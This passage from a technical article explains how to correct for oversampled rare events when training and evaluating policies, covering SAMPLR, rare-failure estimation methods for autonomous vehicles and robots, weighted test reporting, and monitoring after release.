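In the main text, the car chooses its action from the real observation, but in the appendix it uses the fictitious state. The two should be equivalent in this task because the second simulator copies the physical state and the car can't see the ice. In a task where the hidden factor changes what the policy sees, a developer would have to make sure the redrawn state fits everything the policy has already observed.

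Jiang and colleagues compare SAMPLR to Off-Belief Learning, a method for training cooperating agents that also uses fictitious transitions. In Off-Belief Learning, the belief is about how the other agents have acted, and the method prevents agents from developing private signals that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand. SAMPLR treats the curriculum as the other agent, so that the policy can't infer anything from the curriculum's tendency to choose icy tracks.

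### The guarantee and its conditions

Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of histories that the curriculum produces, and let $\overline U(\pi\mid\tau)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect after history $\tau$ at deployment frequencies. SAMPLR aims for the policy with the largest value of

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\big[\overline U(\pi\mid\tau)\big].$$

A policy can respond to each history separately, so a policy that maximises this average does what is best for deployment after every history that the curriculum produces. The curriculum changes which histories the policy practises, but the best action after each one stays the same because of the condition on hidden factors described earlier.

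The main theorem is about policies that are only approximately optimal. Suppose the curriculum draws the levels on which the policy's regret is largest, and the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on histories from those levels. Then for every level $\theta$ and every other policy $\pi'$,

$$\overline U_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;\overline U_\theta(\pi')-\varepsilon,$$

where $\overline U_\theta$ is the average over histories from level $\theta$, again with what follows judged at deployment frequencies. The proof is short. The policy's shortfall on the levels the curriculum chose is at most $\varepsilon$, and no other level has a larger one.

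Training at natural frequencies limits only the average shortfall, which, as explained earlier, allows a much larger one on rare levels.

The theorem describes the end point of ideal training. In practice, PLR only estimates regret, it searches a limited number of levels, and the learning algorithm may not get close to the best policy. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that developers can reset to any exact state, which many robotics and game simulators allow but a learned simulator or a real robot may not. Simulating each training step a second time requires more computation.

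The developer must also know the deployment frequencies. Jiang and colleagues suggest taking them from existing data or from the rules of the task, as in games of chance, or estimating them from samples during training. An error in the estimate carries over to the policy, as it does with importance weights. If the developer overestimates the frequency of ice tenfold, SAMPLR will train a car to drive as though ice were ten times as common as it is.

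For the ice, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the belief model exactly by counting icy and dry sections. In a more realistic task, a developer might have to train a network to estimate hidden factors from what the policy has observed, and any errors in that network would bias the fictitious transitions. The experiments used an exact belief model to test the correction separately from such errors.

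### The fruit and ice experiments

In the fruit task, where the best policy is always to eat the banana, the choice of fruit affects only the final reward. SAMPLR therefore reduces to naive grounding, and the curriculum controls only the rooms.

Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times, for 200 million steps. The uncorrected curriculum did worst. Agents trained with it, or with plain sampling at natural frequencies, didn't learn to eat the banana consistently. With SAMPLR, the agent chose the banana whenever it got through the rooms. They repeated the test with the apple correct in 50% and 30% of episodes, which are further than the original frequency from the 77% at which the two fruits are equally good. The uncorrected curriculum then did less harm, because it would have had to shift the frequency more to change the best choice.

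In the driving task, ice appears along the whole track, so SAMPLR and naive grounding differ. The cars trained for 5 million steps on randomly generated tracks, and Jiang and colleagues then tested them on longer, more complex tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with standard errors.

| Training method | Deployment ice frequencies | 40% ice |
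|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling at natural frequencies | 581 ± 23 | 95 ± 41 |
| Uncorrected curriculum | 543 ± 21 | 43 ± 38 |
| Curriculum, with ice drawn naturally | 618 ± 6 | 75 ± 39 |
| SAMPLR | 616 ± 6 | 195 ± 11 |

The uncorrected curriculum did worst in both tests. It had shown the car less ice than plain sampling did, whereas in the paper's opening example too much ice makes a car over-cautious. SAMPLR showed the car the most ice per section driven, yet the car's return at deployment frequencies was practically the same as when it trained on naturally drawn ice. This is good evidence that the correction kept the extra ice from making the car too cautious.

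SAMPLR's advantage over plain sampling at deployment frequencies is less certain, because the difference of 35 is only about one and a half standard errors. But the comparison gave each method the same number of simulated steps, and the methods based on PLR, including SAMPLR, learned from only half of their episodes. For the same number of updates, SAMPLR's advantage on icy tracks was larger.

Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement at 40% ice is significant at p < 0.001. The standard errors in the table suggest weaker evidence, since SAMPLR outscores plain sampling by about 100, or roughly 2.4 standard errors. The smaller p-value may come from counting each track's results separately. SAMPLR also had the highest average at 20%, 60% and 80% ice, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

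### Very rare hidden events

The ice task suited SAMPLR because ice was fairly common, at about 6% of sections on average. If SAMPLR trained the car in the van example, PLR could put a child behind every tenth van. Whenever a child stepped into view, the belief model would assign a probability of 1 to the child being there, so the car would practise braking at full weight, which is an advantage over weighting whole episodes.

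However, the car also has to choose its passing speed before it can see whether a child is behind the van. For that decision, the second simulator would redraw the child at the deployment frequency, so only one fictitious transition in 100,000 would include a child. The estimated value of passing fast would therefore be as noisy as in training at natural frequencies, no matter how many children PLR placed behind the vans.

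A developer could fix this by running the second simulator twice for each such decision, once with a child and once without, and averaging the results with weights of 0.00001 and 0.99999. With many hidden factors, there would be too many combinations to simulate, so the second simulator could instead draw the rare ones more often and give each fictitious transition an importance weight. Each transition starts again from the main simulator's state, so its weight corrects for only that draw and doesn't build up over the episode as it does in the 50-section road.

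Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a combination or compare SAMPLR with importance weights. A useful first experiment would be to train cars on the black-ice tracks with SAMPLR, with one weight per track, and with both, then repeat the comparison with ice a thousand times rarer.

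## Testing a policy at deployment frequencies

Developers often test a policy on scenarios they held back from its training library. If half the vans in the library hide a child, half the vans in the test do too, so the test repeats the sampling error. A car that brakes at every van avoids every collision in this test, and only half its stops are needless. On real streets, where one van in 100,000 hides a child, 99,999 of every 100,000 stops are needless.

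Such a test can also rank two cars in the wrong order. In the earlier van example, the loss is 1 for braking and 1,000 for hitting a child. A car that brakes only when its sensor sounds an alarm misses 1.99% of hidden children, so its average loss is 20.88 at a van with a child and 0.0049 at a van without one. If half the vans hide a child, it loses 10.44 per van, while a car that always brakes loses 1. At the real frequency, the car that always brakes loses almost 200 times as much as the car that waits for an alarm. The two cars' losses are equal when about one van in 21 hides a child, so developers who test at any higher rate will pick the wrong car.

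### Results for each event, and a weighted average

A test report should give the policy's performance in each event and also an average that weights each event by its deployment frequency. For the two cars, it would look like this:

| | Always brakes | Brakes on an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 vans with a child | 0 | 1.99 |
| Needless stops per 100 vans without a child | 100 | 0.49 |
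| Total loss over 100,000 real vans | 100,000 | 511 |

The average alone could hide the fact that a car is dangerous. Suppose a child is hidden behind one in 100,000 vans. One car stops for every hidden child but also at 1% of the other vans, while another never stops and hits the child. Over 100,000 vans, both lose about 1,000. The results for each event show the difference. A team in another city can also multiply these results by its own frequencies without repeating the tests, as long as the car's sensors and brakes work equally well there.

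The two parts of the report need test runs of different sizes. With 1,000 vans of each kind, developers can measure to within about one percentage point the share of hidden children that the second car hits. But 490 of that car's total loss of 511 comes from needless stops, which happen only 0.49 times per 100 vans. Testing 1,000 vans without a child therefore leaves a standard error of about 220 on the total. Testing 10,000 would reduce it to about 70.

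The frequencies used as weights should come from a different count than the one used to set the sampler. If developers use one wrong estimate for both, the average will look good even though the policy is wrong for real streets.

### The frequency sweep

In a *frequency sweep*, a developer tests the same policy in the same simulator at many event rates, changing nothing else. The developer also trains a reference policy at each rate and tests it at that rate. On a graph of return against event rate, the gap between the two curves is the policy's shortfall. Unlike the swap test described earlier, a sweep can show what kind of mistake the policy makes without a real-world trial.

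In the earlier example of a road with invisible ice, fast driving returns 100 on a dry section and −400 on an icy one, medium speed returns 85 and 0, and slow driving returns 45 and 40. Suppose training at each rate finds the best of these speeds. The table gives the shortfalls of three cars, one of which drives fast but had so little training on ice that it returns −600 there.

| Icy sections | Reference return | Shortfall, slow car | Shortfall, fast car | Shortfall, fast car with little practice |
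|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 90 | 45.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 76.5 | 32 | 26.5 | 46.5 |
| 30% | 59.5 | 16 | 109.5 | 169.5 |
| 60% | 42 | 0 | 242 | 362 |

The slow car is overcautious. Its shortfall is largest when ice is rare and disappears only when more than half the sections are icy, which suggests that the sampler drew far too much ice. The car with little practice has no shortfall on dry roads, but its shortfall grows as ice becomes more common.

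A growing shortfall isn't a fault in itself. The practised fast car does badly at 10% ice, but it is exactly right if the deployment rate is 2%. The developer should look first at the shortfall at the deployment rate, and then at whether it shrinks towards higher or lower rates. A shortfall of about the same size at every rate probably has a cause unrelated to the event, such as poor steering.

A policy that handles the event well but underestimates how often it occurs also does worse as the rate rises. The developer can distinguish this from lack of practice by repeating the test with the hazard in plain view, for example with the child standing in front of the van. A car that only underestimates the number of hidden children will stop in time, while a car that has rarely practised emergency braking may not.

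For a simple event, the developer doesn't need to run the policy at every rate. If each episode contains the event at most once and the policy can't estimate the rate as it goes, its average return at rate $r$ is

$$U_r(\pi)=(1-r)\,R_0(\pi)+r\,R_1(\pi),$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are its average returns without and with the event. This is a straight line, and the results for each event already determine it. A car that estimates the day's ice rate from the road behind it can change its speed as ice becomes more common, so the developer has to test it at each rate.

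Training the reference policies takes most of the resources, and those policies can also be poor. A car trained at 2% ice, for example, may have had too little practice on ice. The developer should therefore test every reference policy at every rate and compare the policy being evaluated with the best reference policy at each rate. If a car trained at 10% ice beats one trained at 2% when both are tested at 2%, the car trained at 2% needed more practice. Three training rates may be enough: the estimated deployment rate, one well above it and one well below it. Each rate needs several training runs because results vary by chance.

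Jiang and colleagues ran tests with black-ice rates from 20% to 80%, which was close to a sweep. But they didn't train a car at each of those rates, so it is unclear how much of the decline in returns a better car could have avoided.

### Finding rare failures

A sweep requires the developer to know which event causes trouble. Otherwise, the developer can run the policy at deployment frequencies and wait for it to fail. Testing a reliable policy this way takes an enormous number of runs, because $n$ runs without a failure only put an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

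Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how to find rare failures with fewer test episodes. They tested a simulated racing car that should not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid robot that should not fall over. A typical humanoid policy, trained for about 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, a tester using plain sampling would have needed more episodes than the training had used.

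They trained a second network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the policy fails from a starting situation $x$, such as a particular track or posture. The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from episodes recorded during training, when earlier versions of the policy failed more often. To search for a failure, they sampled many situations at their natural frequencies and ran the policy only in the one with the highest predicted risk.

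A search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. To estimate the rate, the program drew situations at their natural frequencies and ran each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk of failure. A situation with a predicted risk of 1% therefore had a 10% chance of being run, and a failure there counted ten times as much as one in a situation that was certain to be run. These are importance weights like those used in training. Multiplying the weighted failure rate by the average chance of a run gives an estimate of the natural rate. The estimate is correct on average even if $f$ is inaccurate, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being run.

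| Task for the tester | Method | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median episodes) | Plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | Guided by predicted risk | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of three | Plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | Guided by predicted risk | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving for finding a failure was a factor of 198 with the racing car and 3,100 with the humanoid. The saving for estimating the failure rate was much smaller, at about 14 and 34, because the tester has to sample every kind of failure, not only the easiest to find. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Plain sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so a developer could only have picked among those at random. The guided estimates led to a policy that failed less than a third as often.

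The method depends on earlier versions of the policy failing in situations similar to those where the final version fails. If the final policy has a new weakness, the network may assign near-zero risk to the situations that expose it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its result if it finds several failures.

### Dangerous traffic with corrected weights

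In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance weights to whole traffic scenes. The surrounding vehicles in their simulator drive as vehicles do in recordings of real traffic, except that at selected moments a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cut in. They weighted each crash by how likely those manoeuvres are in ordinary traffic.

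Training this network is hard because most moments in traffic contain no danger. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the safe moments, hence "dense" in the method's name. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes more often, while a network trained on all the steps learned almost nothing. As explained earlier, discarding ordinary driving can make a car learn to drive too slowly, but that problem doesn't arise here because the network controls the test traffic, not the car.

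On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in six million trips of 400 metres. A tester would have needed 190 million ordinary trips to estimate this rate to within 30%, but only 91,000 with the dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres on three lanes, the dangerous traffic reduced the number of trips needed by a factor of about 940. The researchers also drove a real car on two closed tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million under ordinary traffic.

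Without the weights, the crash rate would make the car look far worse than it is. In the 400-metre trips with the dangerous traffic, the car crashed about once in 310 runs, around 20,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so the estimate leaves out crashes on ice.

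Seeing many failures in testing doesn't guarantee a good estimate of their probability. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) simulates a car that follows another at 70 km/h and crashes if its camera system fails to detect the braking vehicle ahead in too many images in a row. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary runs. With a crude sampler that made missed detections common, it crashed in 748 of 1,000 runs, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was about $5\times10^{-44}$. With a sampler that learned which missed detections led to crashes, it crashed in 52 of 100 runs, and the estimate was about $5\times10^{-15}$, roughly $10^{29}$ times higher.

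The crude sampler had mostly produced crashes that would almost never happen and had missed the more likely ones. Its standard error was less than half the estimate, so the problem wasn't apparent from the standard error. Even the higher estimate is probably too low for a real car, because the model treats each missed detection as independent of the last, given the vehicles' positions, but whatever hides a vehicle in one image will often hide it in the next.

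### Newer methods

Later work has tried to cover all the ways a policy can fail. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, explain that a search program often settles on one kind of failure, such as the most likely or the first it finds. In their example, a controller balances a pole that can fall left or right, and a search program may make it fall to only one side. They train several samplers and combine the results.

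Including the natural distribution among the combined samplers limits the importance weights. If a tenth of the runs come from the natural distribution and the developer computes the weights for the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. This makes the estimate less noisy, but it does little to find a kind of failure that all the other samplers miss.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances such as sensor noise. They train it in rounds on the disturbances that bring the system being tested closest to failure. They aim to reproduce each kind of failure in its natural proportion, which would help developers decide what to fix first.

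They tested it on five problems, including an autopilot that keeps a fighter jet from hitting the ground, and report that it covered the different kinds of failure better than two older methods. To check the results on a simulated moon lander, which failed about once in 1.8 million runs, they needed two billion ordinary runs, which took 520 days of computing. The new method was limited to 100,000 runs.

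To use these methods, a developer still needs to know how common each situation is in deployment. If the developer uses the wrong frequencies, even a perfect estimator will give the wrong failure rate. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that this distribution is known. It also argues that showing that a car can fail in city traffic is trivial, so it is more useful to measure how often it fails and in which ways.

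Tests that only count crashes also can't detect overcaution. A car that brakes at every van would do very well in most of them. An overcautious car makes needless stops often, so a few hundred ordinary runs are enough to find them. Developers need the special methods only for the rare failures.

### Why failure counts from training mislead

Training records already contain many failures, which can help test the final policy. Uesato and colleagues restarted the final policy in every situation where it had failed during training, and this often found a failure faster than plain sampling. But one of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all of those situations and could still fall in others.

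*BlinkMimic* gives another reason for caution, because its humanoid robot may fail at different movements in training than in deployment. During training, the policy acts with added noise, and the simulator varies the physics at random. The deployed policy is a running average of the trained versions and acts without noise. Some movements may be impossible to learn under the random physics, so the robot keeps failing at them in training even if the deployed policy succeeds. If the sampler restarts episodes where training failures are most common, those movements take up more and more of the training, while a movement that fails only under deployment conditions gets no extra practice.

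The recipe therefore tests the deployed policy separately during training:

1. After 1,000 training iterations, and every 125 iterations from then on, a second simulator runs the deployed policy without noise or random physics.
2. It covers all 40 recorded movements, which last 2.45 hours in total, by dividing them into stretches of six seconds and assigning a simulated robot to each.
3. Each robot starts four to nine seconds before its stretch, so that it arrives there with the errors it has built up by itself.
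4. The program records the second in which each robot first fails and spreads the count over that second and the ten before it, because the mistake that causes a fall often comes earlier. Older counts gradually lose weight.
5. The training sampler uses the resulting map to place 15% of its restarts.

In an earlier version of the recipe, this reduced late failures from 55 to 14 over three training runs, out of roughly 7,700 test runs in each case. The developer had decided in advance to call the method effective if failures fell by at least 40%, so this is good evidence. In the final version, other improvements had already removed most failures. The separate test reduced the rest from 18 to 9, but the results of individual training runs overlapped, so the drop could be due to chance. Restarting more often at training failures had not helped.

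All of this took place in simulation, where "deployment conditions" meant no noise and unchanging physics. A developer with a real robot would have to test the policy with the sensor noise, floors and battery levels it will encounter in use. Developers can use training records to help decide where to look for failures, as Uesato and colleagues did, but they have to measure the failure rate on the policy they intend to release.

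### Testing language models on real requests

For a language model, a random sample of real requests gives the weighted average directly, because each kind of request appears at its deployment frequency. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it used an unreleased model to replay recent conversations, as described earlier. Standard benchmarks give results for each kind of task, but people often average the results as if every kind of task were equally common in use.

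Bounhar and colleagues' training for shorter reasoning halved response length on average across six equally weighted benchmarks, although responses to school word problems became slightly longer. If 90% of a product's requests resembled the school problems and 10% resembled the benchmarks' competition problems, the training would shorten the average response by 29%. If the split were 99% to 1%, the reduction would be less than 1%.

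Samples of real requests are less useful for very rare behaviour. OpenAI's replay covered about 1.3 million conversations, so a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not have appeared. For such faults, developers can use the extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, described earlier. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few requests with the largest *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to a request shows the unwanted behaviour.

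The 99th percentile of the elicitation probabilities is roughly the largest to expect among 100 requests, and the 99.99th percentile is roughly the largest to expect among 10,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest probability is typically one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000 requests, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 requests. If it keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests, a million requests should include one that produces the behaviour 1% of the time.

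Developers could combine the two approaches by taking the requests for the forecast from replayed conversations. If they used a collection of attacks instead, the forecast would apply to a product whose users are all attackers, and developers would need a separate forecast for ordinary users.

### Monitoring after release

Frequencies can change after release, so developers should keep counting. They need to log ordinary cases as well as failures. If cars upload only recordings of hard braking, nobody can calculate how often they brake per van. Useful counts include:

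| What to count | Self-driving car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Vans passed, by place and hour | Requests, by kind |
| Events | Children who were behind the vans | Requests that reviewers judge harmful |
| The policy's responses | Stops, with and without a child | Refusals and response lengths, by kind of request |
| Results | Collisions and near misses | Complaints and repeated requests |

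Hidden factors are the hardest to count because the policy doesn't observe them when it acts. A car can often detect them afterwards, for instance with a rear camera that shows the space behind a van it has just passed. With a language model, the user's intent may never become clear, so people have to review a random sample of both refused and answered requests. Measuring the frequency of rare events also requires a large fleet. If the fleet passes a million vans a day, it should record about ten hidden children each day, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% after ten days.

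A change in frequency is a reason to retrain only if it changes the best policy. In the ice example, fast driving is best until about 3.6% of sections are icy. Suppose the developers trained for 2% and the cars then find 60 icy sections among 2,000, or 3%. If the sections are independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but fast driving is probably still best, so the developers should keep counting. If the cars instead find 100 icy sections, or 5%, the rate is almost certainly above 3.6%, and the developers should retrain. In practice, ice comes in cold spells, so they would need data from many days before trusting either figure.

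In the van example, the best policy stays the same under much larger changes in frequency. If children stand behind one van in 20,000, five times the expected rate, the car should still brake only on an alarm. Developers can work out such limits before release and set them as triggers, so they don't have to argue about each change as it happens.

The counts can also show that retraining at new frequencies would not help. If children are as common as expected but the car hits more of them than in the tests, the sampler is probably not the cause, and developers should first check the sensors, the brakes and the simulator's model of how children move. If the car also stops needlessly at more vans than in the tests, they should start with the sensors.

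The logs should have a category for events that the sampler never drew, because developers have no test results for these events to multiply by their frequencies. Sinha and colleagues note that their estimates only cover failures within the modelled environment, and recommend separate checks for unfamiliar conditions in the real world. Even a single case, such as a horse on the motorway, is a reason to add the event to the simulator and test the policy on it. Whether to retrain then depends on how badly the policy handles the event and how often it is likely to recur.
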